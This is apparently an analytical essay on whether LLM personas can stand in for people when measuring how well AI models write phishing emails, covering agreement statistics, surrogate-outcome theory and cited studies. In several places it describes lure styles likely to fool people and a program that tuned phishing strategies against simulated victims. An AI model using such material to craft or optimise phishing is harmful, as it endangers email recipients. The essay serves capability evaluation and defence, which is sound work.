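Every model became harder to persuade when Chen and colleagues asked it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer. The order of the appeals stayed much the same, but closely ranked pairs could swap places. In role-play, reason alone did slightly better than emotion with credibility (50% against 49%), but for observers it fell below 27%, while emotion with credibility stayed above 29%.

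None of these models had a persona, because the forum data contains little information about the posters. Kuric and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that a detailed profile would improve the match, though it might. In their interface studies, GPT-4.1's clicks were no more accurate when it was given a description of the real sample than when it was given a generic one.

Their group-level simulation picked the most popular element in 71% of the 45 tasks. But it usually gave nearly all the clicks to one element, often one whose label repeated words from the task, and it missed second and third choices that many people had made. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on spread its clicks a little more widely, but they matched people's no better. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, whose platform runs such tests on real people, so they have a commercial interest in the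 answer. Still, the wrong clicks they describe are specific enough to be useful.

### Lures likely to change places

No one has tested these biases on phishing emails, so what follows is inference. A bias reverses the order of two lures only if it favours the weaker one by more than the gap between their human rates. In the ChangeMyView data, people favoured emotion over credibility by 11 points. The models were 17 points too low on emotion and 1 point too low on credibility, so they favoured credibility by 5 points. Two lures should mostly keep their order if they rely on the same kind of appeal or if their human rates are far apart.

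Personas are most likely to rank two lures in the wrong order when one is emotional and the other official. They may rank a stranded colleague's plea for help too low and a notice from a named security officer too high. Unexpected lures, such as an offer of free coffee, may also rank too low, because models favour messages close to the topic already in their context, which for a persona is probably the job in its description. If models match words in email as they do in interfaces, a link labelled "restore shared calendar" will get too many clicks from a persona whose instructions mention a shared calendar.

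Two phishing emails, each sent to about 5,000 NIST staff, provide real data for such a test. One was a Valentine's e-card from a "secret admirer", which had little to do with work, and the other was a security token email from a supposed "Director of Identity and Access Management". The e-card got more clicks, 11.0% against 8.7%. A simulation with these biases would reverse that order. It might also class the token email as textbook phishing and have the personas ignore both emails, which would produce a tie. The simulation would also need to specify which personas own a token. At NIST, 43% of staff had none, and if only owners clicked, the rate among them was about 15%, higher than the e-card's.

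A more direct test would be to write each of ten scenarios twice, once as an emotional appeal and once with official credentials, and send each version to 200 people and their personas. That gives 2,000 people per style, enough for a good chance of detecting a gap of about 3 points. Getting permission for the emotional versions may be the hard part. Rozema and Davis had to leave out distressing lures, such as family emergencies, because the company asked them to, so human data will probably be scarcest for the lures that personas seem most likely to get wrong.

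## Does a persona act like the person it is modelled on?

To measure per-persona agreement, a tester compares Maria's response to the calendar email with her persona's response, and does the same for every other participant. The share of matching responses is a poor score because, if one person in ten clicks, personas that never click would match 90% of responses.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose 1,000 people and their personas receive the same lure, with these invented results:

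| | Persona clicked | Persona didn't click | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person clicked | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Person didn't click | 72 | 828 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The simulated and human click rates are both 10%. Person and persona agree in 856 cases (85.6%), less often than with the never-click personas. Only 28 of the 100 people who clicked had a persona that also clicked.

*Cohen's kappa* removes the agreement that chance would produce. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected when the personas' clicks have nothing to do with their people's, then

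κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If a persona and the person it is modelled on each clicked 10% of the time, independently of each other, both would click in 1% of cases and neither would in 81%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.82, and κ = (0.856 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.2. For the personas that never click, the observed agreement, p_o, and p_e are both 0.9, so κ is 0.

The *phi coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no outcomes. If a is the number of pairs in which both click, d the number in which neither does, and b and c the two kinds of mismatch, then

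φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

φ is also 0.2 here, because φ equals κ whenever the two click rates are the same. When the rates differ, neither score can reach 1. If 650 of the 1,000 personas click, including the persona of every person who clicked, κ is only 0.11 and φ is 0.24. A low score can therefore result from the wrong click rate as well as from the wrong personas clicking. To separate the two, the tester can run each persona many times, rank the personas by how often they click, and count how many of the human clickers' personas are in the top 10%.

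Kappa can also be too high if the tester pools different lures. Suppose 2% of people click on one lure and 30% on another, and personas click at random at the same two rates. κ is 0 within each lure but 0.15 over both together, because people and personas both click more often on the second lure. The tester should calculate κ for each lure and then average, or subtract each lure's click rate before correlating.

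When there is no real relation, the standard error of φ is about 1/√n. For a lure with 200 recipients that is 0.07, too large to conclude much about that lure alone. Across the 8,000 responses from 2,000 people in the matched experiment described earlier, it is roughly 0.01 or a little more. That experiment is too small to rank most of its 40 lures, but it can still show whether the personas resemble their own people at all.

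### How consistent are people with themselves?

Maria might click on a phishing email on Friday and ignore a similar one on Monday. This inconsistency limits how accurately her behaviour can be predicted. That limit is called the *retest ceiling*, and for phishing it could be very low.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed 14,733 employees for 15 months, during which each received up to eight simulated phishing emails. About 32% clicked on at least one link or attachment, but few did so repeatedly. Luck alone could produce this pattern. If everyone had the same 4.7% chance of clicking on each of eight emails, 32% would click at least once and only 5% more than once. Employees aged 18 and 19 were more likely than others to click repeatedly, so people do differ, but a single click usually doesn't show that someone is gullible.

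Suppose a fifth of the staff click on 30% of lures and the rest click on 5%, for an average of 10%. If the same people received two equally good lures, κ between their first and second responses would be only 0.11. Perfect personas, each clicking with exactly its person's probability, would also score 0.11 against the staff's responses in a single run. Averaged over many runs, the personas' click rates could correlate with the staff's single responses at up to √0.11, or 0.33, so a correlation of 0.2 would be respectable in a workplace like this.

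A tester can estimate the ceiling by sending some participants a second lure for the same scenario a few weeks later. This estimate will be approximate, because some people will have learned from the first email and the second has to differ from it.

### Personas made from personality traits

The simplest personas describe a type of person. In *Harnessing large language models to simulate realistic human responses to social engineering*, Asfour and Murillo (2023) had GPT-4 play targets defined by the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They concluded that the responses were realistic and that some traits made the targets more susceptible.

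*Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to chats. Its simulator, SE-VSim, generated 1,350 conversations in which one model posed as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency and another played a victim with a given personality. The attacker sought personal details, financial information or intellectual property in 900 of them. Two people and GPT-4o-mini labelled each of these attacks as unsuccessful, partially successful or highly successful. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.796.

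As in the human check of Meta's judge, the raters agreed about transcripts with no human victims, so the figure does not measure how realistic the simulated victims were.

Kumarage and colleagues judged realism by comparing their results with published findings on personality. Highly conscientious simulated victims were more vulnerable when the attacker seemed official, and the paper cites research in which conscientious people follow rules and directives without checking them. But its review of related work also cites research linking low conscientiousness to falling for phishing, so either result would have matched some published findings. The same problem affects the neuroticism results, because the paper suggests both that anxious people engage more readily and that they respond with suspicion.

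The literature on phishing susceptibility is a weak standard for judging personas. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a review that found inconsistent results for many predictors of susceptibility and no single factor that predicts it strongly across settings. Even a reliable trait effect would only describe an average difference between groups, so a simulation could reproduce that difference and still be wrong about nearly everyone in both groups.

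### Personas made from survey answers

A persona based on a real participant can at least be checked against that participant. Choi, Young and Ferrara did this for misinformation in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, a paper from the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media. They had language models play 1,571 people in the United States and South Korea, using profiles that covered their demographics, attitudes, habits and the people they talk to. Models and participants rated the same false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and said whether they would share them.

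The simulated answers correlated moderately with the human ones but followed the profiles far too closely. Profile information explained 4% to 23% of the variation in people's answers and 58% to 87% of the variation in the simulated answers. Part of this gap arises because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of several models before calculating the variation explained, which removes random variation.

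Belief and sharing were also too strongly correlated in the simulations. Their rank correlation was 0.74 to 0.96, compared with 0.34 to 0.61 among people, who sometimes share things they don't believe. A phishing persona with the same fault would click on every email it believed and no others, whereas some people click on emails they suspect.

The models also made almost no use of people's social networks, although these helped predict the human answers. Networks may matter for phishing too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* describes a field study of 133 university finance staff by Wright, Johnson and Kitchens (2023), in which those more central to the flow of work were less susceptible. A persona might ignore Maria's position in the flow of work even if her profile described it.

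In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested much more detailed personas called *digital twins*, each of which simulates one particular person using data about them. They invited participants in the Twin-2K-500 survey to take part in 19 new studies, on topics ranging from hiring algorithms to sharing news, and gave the same studies to the participants' twins. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the answer scale.

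| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75% is only two percentage points better than the 73% achieved by a model with no information about the person. The correlation is more informative because it rises only if the twins of people who give high answers also give high answers. The correlation in the "nothing" row isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, which has the same effect as pooling a weak lure with a strong one. If phishing personas reached a correlation of 0.2, their results would look much like the two-by-two table above, with 28 of the 100 clickers identified.

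The twins' answers were also closer to the model's default answers than to those of the people they represented, and they varied less than people's answers on 154 of 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.

### Why the averages can be right and the individuals wrong

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed these twins along with three other sets of matched human and simulated answers. For each question, they subtracted the average human answer from both the person's answer and the persona's. The squared correlation between the two resulting differences is the share of individual variation that the personas explain.

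Personas explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in people's answers, depending on the dataset. The ceiling was 61.2%, based on asking Twin-2K-500 participants the same questions again about four weeks later. An earlier version of the paper gave the more widely quoted figures of 3% and a ceiling of 54%. The revised version scores Peng and colleagues' twins at a temperature of 0, which raises the twins' figure to 4.4%.

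Ahn and colleagues also compared the personas with a predictor that gives each person the average of other people's answers. Like a persona that never clicks, this predictor uses no information about the individual. It was more accurate than the personas in all four datasets. In the Twin-2K-500 survey, it scored 75.6 out of 100, the personas scored 72.7, and people answering a second time scored 81.6.

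The personas contain some information about the people they are modelled on. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the personas to other participants 10,000 times, the best reassignment explained 0.03% of individual variation, compared with 3% for the correct pairing. A phishing study could easily use the same check. If a persona predicts a stranger's clicks as well as those of the person it is modelled on, its personal details have not improved the prediction.

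In the repeated Twin-2K-500 answers, a general tendency to answer high or low made up 6.4% of individual variation, people's stable reactions to particular questions made up 54.8%, and the rest was noise. The personas recovered only about a tenth of the question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

In phishing, the general part would be Maria's tendency to click on things, and the specific part would be her weakness for emails about calendars. The general part may count for more in phishing than in surveys, because a click means the same thing in every phishing email, while a high answer means something different on every survey question. If so, personas could match people more easily on phishing than on surveys, provided that the profile contains whatever makes people click. Fine-tuning on other data may not supply that information. A model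 trained on 170 social science studies explained 7.6% of individual variation in those studies but only 0.7% in 40 new ones.

### Personas made from past behaviour

Earlier decisions about emails seem a more promising basis than traits or opinions. Cranford, Singh and colleagues, in *Modeling Phishing Susceptibility as Decisions from Experience*, used a cognitive model, a small program that imitates human memory. It stores each email it has seen with the label "phishing" or "legitimate". When a new email arrives, each stored email i gets an activation A_i, which increases with its similarity to the new one and includes some random noise. Its weight in the decision is

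P_i = e^(A_i/t) / Σ e^(A_j/t)

where the sum runs over all the stored emails, and a lower t gives the closest matches more influence. The weighted labels then decide the answer.

The model received the same 60 emails, in the same order, as each of 298 participants. It closely reproduced the groups' rates of correct detections and false alarms, though it was somewhat too sensitive to how many phishing emails appeared in training. In a second task, in which 97 people rated how suspicious emails were, it matched the average ratings and the spread between people.

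But the spread came from starting each run with a different random set of emails in memory. The runs resemble a set of personas that have the right amount of variety but aren't matched to individual participants. Cranford and colleagues say that predicting a specific person's behavior would require that person's own history.

*Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* did this with 297 people from the same kind of experiment. A fine-tuned version of Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, predicted each person's next answer from their earlier emails and answers. It matched individuals better than the memory model or GPT-3.5 did. It performed worse with 10 earlier emails to learn from than with 50.

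The score was the raw share of matching answers, so a perfect phishing detector would do well on it. It would agree 80% of the time with someone who labels 80% of emails correctly, without knowing anything about them. With 50 earlier emails, the models generally fit accurate people better than inaccurate ones. That's a concern for phishing tests, since attackers look for the people who make mistakes. Labelling an email is also different from clicking on it.

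The clearest evidence for using past behaviour comes from research on health messages. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, used data from 301 young smokers who each rated ten messages about quitting on five-point scales. Models that received only a smoker's profile had a kappa near zero. Adding the smoker's ratings of seven other messages raised kappa to about 0.2–0.3, and the best of these models predicted the remaining three ratings exactly in 45–49% of cases.

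Some of the gain may come from learning how a person uses the scale, since someone who rates seven messages "very good" will probably rate the next one the same way. That still helps prediction, but a click history contains less information than seven graded ratings. With a 10% click rate, about half of people will have clicked on none of seven earlier lures, so their histories will look identical.

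Realistic inboxes don't necessarily provide this information either. The Enron archive that Miao and colleagues used shows whom the employees wrote to and what they wrote, but not what they would have done with the invented phishing emails.

### When the individual matters

A tester who only wants the average click rate for a generic lure doesn't need each persona to match its person. In the two-by-two table, 72 personas clicked when their people didn't and 72 did the reverse, so the errors cancelled. The tester still needs evidence that the averages are right. Individual agreement does matter if the tester wants to correct the simulation with a small human sample, because the benefit of that correction depends on how well personas predict their own people.

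Personas that all respond like the average employee can't be used to measure how well an attacker model personalises its lures. Suppose half of the staff click on 16% of emails with a deadline and 4% of emails asking a favour, while the other half do the opposite. An attacker model that works out which kind each person is more likely to click on, and sends that kind, gets a click rate of 16%. One that sends the two kinds at random gets 10%. With average personas, both would get 10%, and the test would not show the difference in skill.

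Personas could also err in the other direction and make personalisation look more dangerous than it is. If they follow their profiles as rigidly as Choi and colleagues' simulated participants did, an attacker that mentions a few words from the profile might do far better against personas than against people. Nobody has tested this with phishing.

Finding vulnerable people depends most directly on individual agreement. If an employer used the personas in the two-by-two table to choose 100 people for extra training, 28 of them would be people who clicked on the lure, compared with about 10 in a random hundred. The personas are therefore nearly three times as good as chance. But the employer would also train 72 people who ignored the lure and miss 72 of the 100 who clicked.

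## When does the order of lures fix the order of attackers?

A tester who only wants to know which attacker model phishes best can tolerate personas that click far too often, and even personas that don't match their own people. The tester needs the simulated ranking of attackers to match the human one, and there is a short argument for expecting that it will. Let H be an attacker's overall human click rate, meaning its average over all the scenarios, and let S be its overall simulated rate. Suppose that for every attacker

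S = g(H)

where g is an increasing function, so a higher human rate always gives a higher simulated rate. The attacker with the higher H then also has the higher S. It makes no difference whether g triples every rate or squeezes them all between 60% and 70%, because the ranking survives any distortion of this kind.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that the same function applies to every attacker's overall rate. A rank correlation across lures doesn't establish this, because it shows only that lures that fool more people tend to fool more personas. A simulator can reproduce that correlation and still put the attackers in the wrong order.

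### Averaging can reverse the order

Suppose attackers A and B each write one lure for the same two scenarios. The figures here and in the next two tables are invented.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's lures, people | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| B's lures, people | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A's lures, personas | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| B's lures, personas | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The personas rank the lures in the same order as people do, with A's weak lure last, B's two lures tied in the middle, and A's strong lure first. But A has the higher overall rate among people, 25% to 20%, while B leads among personas, 60% to 45%. The simulated rate rises 50 points as the human rate goes from 5% to 20%, but only 20 points as it goes from 20% to 45%. In the simulation, B's advantage in scenario 1 therefore outweighs A's advantage in scenario 2, even though A's is larger among people.

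The tester can calculate how much distortion would reverse A's lead. Among people, A is 25 points ahead in the high-range scenario and 15 behind in the low-range one. The order reverses only if a human percentage point corresponds to more than 25/15, or about 1.7, times as many simulated points in the low range as in the high range. Here it corresponds to 3.3 simulated points in the low range and 0.8 in the high range, a ratio of about 4, so the order reverses. If g were a straight line, the ratio would be 1 and averaging could not reverse the order.

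Very uniform personas produce the most extreme curve. If they all click on every lure above some level of persuasiveness and on none below it, an attacker's simulated rate is the share of its lures above that threshold. If the threshold is at lures that 10% of humans click, A scores 50% and B scores 100%. If it is at 30%, A still scores 50% but B scores 0%. The tester doesn't know where the threshold is, so either attacker could come first.

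Averaging is safe when, for every threshold, the share of A's lures above it is at least as large as the share of B's. A's average then can't fall below B's under any increasing function, because adding up threshold steps can produce any increasing curve. Statisticians call this condition *stochastic dominance*. To check for it, the tester sorts each attacker's lures by human rate, compares the weakest with the weakest, the next with the next, and so on, and confirms that A's rate is at least as high in every pair. A fails here because its weakest lure has a lower rate (5%) than B's (20%).

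Economists have the same problem with happiness surveys, which also record answers on a scale whose steps may be unequal. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, respond to the argument, made in two papers, that stretching the scale without changing the order of the answers can reverse many published results.

A tester who knows the curve can avoid the reversal by converting each lure's simulated rate into a human rate before averaging. In the example, 10, 60 and 80 become 5, 20 and 45, and A ranks first again. But learning the curve requires human data, and the conversion works only if the same curve applies to both attackers.

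### Agreement about scenarios can hide errors about attackers

In the next example, the simulator swaps the two attackers' rates in every scenario.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's lures, people | 2% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 25.5% |
| B's lures, people | 4% | 12% | 32% | 62% | 27.5% |
| A's lures, personas | 4% | 12% | 32% | 62% | 27.5% |
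| B's lures, personas | 2% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 25.5% |

Each of the eight lures is one rank out of place, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 8)/(8 × 63), or about 0.90. Despite this high correlation, the simulation reverses the order of the attackers in every scenario, since B does better than A with people but worse with personas.

The correlation is high because the scenarios differ far more than the attackers do. Scenario 4 is stronger than scenario 1 whoever writes the email. The personas recognise this, and most pairs of lures test only that kind of difference. The problem grows with the number of scenarios. The matched experiment described earlier has four attackers and ten scenarios. Its 40 lures form 780 pairs, but only 60 compare two attackers on the same scenario. If the scenarios were far enough apart, a simulator could get all 60 wrong and still reach a Kendall correlation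 of 0.85.

The tester should therefore calculate agreement within each scenario and then average. For the eight lures above, the result is −1.

### Personas can respond to an attacker's style

Suppose attacker A writes short, chatty notes and attacker B writes formal notices full of job titles. People click slightly more on A's. Personas click too often on both, at twice the human rate on A's lures and three times the human rate on B's.

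| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's lures, people | 6% | 12% | 21% | 13% |
| B's lures, people | 5% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| A's lures, personas | 12% | 24% | 42% | 26% |
| B's lures, personas | 15% | 30% | 45% | 30% |

The personas rank A's three lures correctly, and B's three as well. But in every scenario, A's lure fools more people than B's and fewer personas. No single function links the human and simulated rates, because a lure that fools 12% of people would fool 24% of personas if A wrote it and 36% if B did.

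Whether a style effect changes the ranking depends on how close the attackers' success rates are. The personas exaggerate B's rates 1.5 times as much as A's, which is enough to put B ahead, because A's lead of 13% to 10% is a ratio of only 1.3. If A fooled 20% of people and B 10%, a ratio of 2, the same effect would leave A ahead.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) measured an error of this kind in language models that grade other models' answers. Five AI configurations answered 4,961 questions. GPT-4.1 nano, a cheaper model than GPT-5, graded the answers, and GPT-5's grades counted as correct. Landesberg and Narayan used answers from one configuration to fit a curve that converts nano's grades into GPT-5's. The curve also worked for three other configurations, but it overrated the fifth, which had instructions to give confusing, unhelpful answers, by 0.31 on a scale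 from 0 to 1. That configuration still ranked last because its answers were so much worse. The experiment shows that a curve learned from one writer can fail badly on another, but it did not measure how people react, since the standard was GPT-5's grades.

Style could matter most when a tester compares AI attackers with human ones. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), language models chose between items, such as products and papers, using descriptions written by humans or by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models favoured the machine-written descriptions more often than human judges did. If personas share this preference, they will overrate AI-written phishing relative to emails by human experts.

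Comparisons between AI attackers may be safer. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of those experiments, found no detectable extra preference for text from the same model. A model may still favour its own work in other tasks, since Landesberg and Narayan found that GPT-4o-mini graded its own code too generously. It would therefore be wise to use different models as attacker and target, whereas every model in Squire's marketplace test played both roles.

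### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. A *surrogate outcome* is a measurement used in place of the outcome researchers care about because it is quicker, cheaper or less invasive. For example, a trial might measure blood glucose instead of deaths from heart disease. Here, a persona's click is a surrogate for a person's click, and the attackers correspond to the treatments being compared.

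In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell them nothing more about the true outcome. Applied to lures, this becomes

E(human rate | simulated rate, attacker) = E(human rate | simulated rate)

where E stands for the expected value. If two lures have the same simulated rate, the identity of their writers must not help to predict their human rates. The style example fails, because a simulated rate of 24% implies a human rate of 12% for A's lures and 8% for B's. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes Prentice's main requirement as a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

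A heart trial showed the danger of relying on correlation alone. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors hoped that drugs that suppress those beats would save lives. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 1,727 patients whose irregular heartbeats had responded to one of three drugs. Researchers then randomly gave each patient an active drug or a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, reduced the irregular heartbeats that served as a surrogate for the risk of death, but more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on these two drugs died, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo.

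Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment can improve a surrogate that correlates positively with the outcome and still make the outcome worse. In phishing, an attacker could raise the simulated click rate yet fool fewer people, even in a test where simulated and human clicks correlate well.

Unlike an irregular heartbeat, which may itself contribute to a death, a persona's click has no effect on a person. People and personas respond separately to the same text, so any link between their clicks depends on their responding to the same things in it.

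In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of evidence. *Individual-level surrogacy*, which corresponds to ranking lures, means that patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the true outcome. *Trial-level surrogacy*, which corresponds to ranking attackers, means that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the true outcome. One example is pathological complete response in breast cancer, which roughly means that no invasive tumour remains after drug treatment before surgery. Patients who reached it had relapses and other serious events at 0.44 times the rate of those who didn't. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on this surrogate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events.

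Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why the two levels can disagree. One is that patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures whatever treatment they get. Similarly, a plausible phishing scenario raises both human and simulated clicks, whichever attacker writes the lure.

Some surrogates work at both levels. Across eight trials in one type of early breast cancer, a treatment's effect on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. Researchers had to compare several treatments to establish this, and a phishing tester likewise needs human results for several attackers.

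*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions, from earlier work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the surrogate paradox. In phishing terms, if A leads among personas, it can't be behind among people as long as:

- for each attacker, lures with higher simulated rates also have higher human rates;
- A's simulated rates dominate B's, in the sense of having at least as large a share above every threshold;
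- at any given simulated rate, A's lures fool at least as many people as B's.

In the averaging example, B ranks first on the personas although its simulated rates don't dominate A's. In the other two examples, the attacker that ranks first on the personas fools fewer people than the other attacker does at the same simulated rate.

Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, note that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a ranking can be right even when one of them fails. They add that researchers can check the conditions only in a study that measured the true outcome. A tester who has human data for last year's attackers must therefore assume that people and personas will react to a new attacker's style in the same way.

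Another assumption would make the ranking safe. Suppose a persona clicks with probability a when its person would click and with probability b when its person wouldn't, and that a is larger than b. Then

S = b + (a − b) × H

In the two-by-two table in the previous section, a = 28/100 = 0.28 and b = 72/900 = 0.08, so S = 0.08 + 0.2H. If a and b were the same for every attacker and scenario, simulated click rates would rank the attackers in the same order as human click rates, even though the personas identify clickers poorly. A 5-point gap between human click rates would shrink to 1 point in the simulation.

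*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) uses the same assumption, known as *label shift*, to infer a change in an outcome that is hard to measure from a change in one that is easy to measure. The assumption is strong for phishing because it fails if personas make different errors on chatty notes than on formal notices.

### Personas that almost always click

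Near 100%, even a well-behaved curve becomes too flat to rank lures reliably. If lures with human click rates of 10% and 20% have simulated rates of 96% and 98%, distinguishing them takes about 1,140 simulated responses per lure, compared with about 200 human ones. A tester can run that many simulations, but the larger problem is that a style effect of 3 points, which would hardly matter if the rates were far apart, is enough to reverse the order. The same happens near 0%.

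Asking the simulated target for a score doesn't necessarily help. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), language models rated other models' answers, and their scores bunched near the top of the scale. Two of the models gave average ratings between 7 and 8 even to answers that GPT-4 had judged the worse of a pair, and many pairs tied.

A tester can avoid ceilings by using more guarded personas, but then the ranking may depend on their share. In Squire's marketplace test, GPT beat Kimi against the credulous buyer (100% to 90%) but lost against the guarded one (0% to 63%). If w is the share of credulous buyers and the rest are guarded, GPT's overall rate is 100w% and Kimi's is (63 + 27w)%. GPT leads only when w is above about 0.86, so a ranking needs personas in roughly the same proportions as the real recipients.

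### Attackers tuned against the simulator

All of this assumes that the attackers wrote their lures without feedback from the simulated targets. In *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?*, Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki (2025) studied phishing strategies developed with such feedback. Over 30 rounds, a program revised its strategies and kept those that a simulated victim rated most likely to get a click. The rating for a typical strategy rose from about 4.6 to 7.0 out of 10. Sato and colleagues say that the effect on real people is uncertain and that one element of a typical late strategy may have had no clear meaning.

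Part of such a gain will usually be an illusion. Suppose a lure's simulated score is the sum of its real effect on people and a quirk that works only on the model, and that the two are unrelated and normally distributed. If a tester generates many lures and keeps the highest-scoring ones, the share of the simulated gain that carries over to people is, on average,

variance of real effects / (variance of real effects + variance of quirks)

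When lures vary as much in how they benefit from the simulated targets' quirks as in how well they persuade people, half of the simulated gain carries over to people. Repeated tuning can reduce that share if quirks are easier to find than better ways to persuade people.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), which studied AI assistants rather than phishing, compared gains measured with a simulated user to human results. One assistant trained with a language model playing the user. Its scores with that simulated user rose, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. Another assistant, whose simulator was trained on user data, won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained version. Tuning against a simulator can therefore produce real gains, but their size depends on the simulator.

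Ranking a tuned attacker against untuned ones is unfair because tuning can raise its success with personas much more than its success with people. Suppose A fools 12% of people and B fools 10%, and both rates triple with personas, to 36% and 30%. If tuning raises B's rate to 45% with personas but only 11% with people, B ranks first in the simulation even though A still fools more people. A tester can cause the same problem by accident, for example by trying several prompts for one attacker and keeping whichever does best against the personas. Every attacker should get the same number of attempts, and the targets in the final test should run on a model that nobody used for tuning. A new model doesn't remove the problem entirely, because different models can share quirks.

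### Decisions that need an order and decisions that need a rate

Even a correct ranking answers only some of a tester's questions.

| Decision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Which of ten models to test on people first | An order |
| Whether a new model phishes better than its predecessor | The order of those two models |
| Whether a model phishes better than a human expert | An order that includes the expert's lures |
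| Whether a model fools more than 15% of people | A rate, or models with known human rates to compare it with |
| How many attacks a safeguard prevents | The difference between two rates |
| Whether staff training is worth its cost | Disclosure rates and the losses that follow |

Three attackers that fool 10%, 11% and 12% of people have the same ranking as three that fool 10%, 30% and 60%, but which one criminals use matters much more in the second case. A tester can't distinguish the two cases from the gaps between simulated rates without knowing the curve that relates simulated rates to human rates.

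A ranking can sometimes show whether a model is above or below a threshold. Suppose a developer will add safeguards to any model that fools more than 15% of people, and earlier experiments put two older models at 8% and 12%. If a ranking correctly places a new model between them, the new model must fool between 8% and 12% of people for the same recipients and scenarios, which is below the threshold. If it ranks above both, its rate could be 13% or 40%, and only a human test can show whether it exceeds 15%.

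Ranking AI models against each other also doesn't show how they compare with human attackers. In Czybik and colleagues' study, emails written by a researcher had more than twice the click rate of the models' personalised emails. A tester making this comparison has to include human-written lures in the same simulation and check that the personas aren't biased towards the machine-written ones.

### Screening attackers with a simulated ranking

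A defender of simulated targets can reply that a rough ranking is enough for screening. A tester who has ten attacker models but can fund human tests for only three could use the simulation to choose the three. If the most dangerous model ranks second or third in the simulation, it still gets tested on people, and that test measures how often they click or disclose information.

A simulation with inaccurate rates is best used for ranking. Landesberg and Narayan's results give some support for this, since the cheap model's uncorrected grades put 90.9% of pairs of configurations in the right order, even though none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value. However, one of the five configurations was deliberately bad, which made some of the pairs easy to order.

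Screening can still work if neighbours in the ranking swap places, but it fails if a style effect puts a strong attacker at the bottom. To guard against this, the tester can run a fourth human test on a model chosen at random from the other seven. This protection is weak because a particular misplaced model has only a one-in-seven chance of being picked.

Before relying on the screen, the tester should run a matched experiment on several attackers with clearly different styles, using scenarios that weren't used to choose the simulator's settings. More lures can't make up for too few attackers, because the chance of guessing the right order depends on the number of attackers. It is 1 in 24 for four attackers and 1 in 720 for six.

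The tester can then look for style effects by fitting one curve to all the lures and checking whether any attacker's human rates lie mostly above or below it. Landesberg and Narayan recommend about 50 to 200 expensive grades per configuration for this kind of check. Clicks are less informative than grades. With a click rate of 10%, testing 200 people gives an attacker's average only to within about 4 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large error but not one that reverses the order of two attackers with similar rates.

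How large a simulated lead must be to mean anything depends on the size of these errors. Hsiao and colleagues ask how far the link between surrogate and outcome would have to shift to reverse a conclusion. In the style example, B leads by 30% to 26% in simulation, a ratio of 1.15. If personas have exaggerated some attackers' rates up to 1.5 times as much as others', that error alone could explain the lead, and B would need a simulated rate above 39% to count as ahead. Medical statisticians call the smallest surrogate effect that reliably predicts a real one the *surrogate threshold effect*. Hsiao and colleagues note that estimating it takes several studies. In phishing, it would take human results for several attackers.

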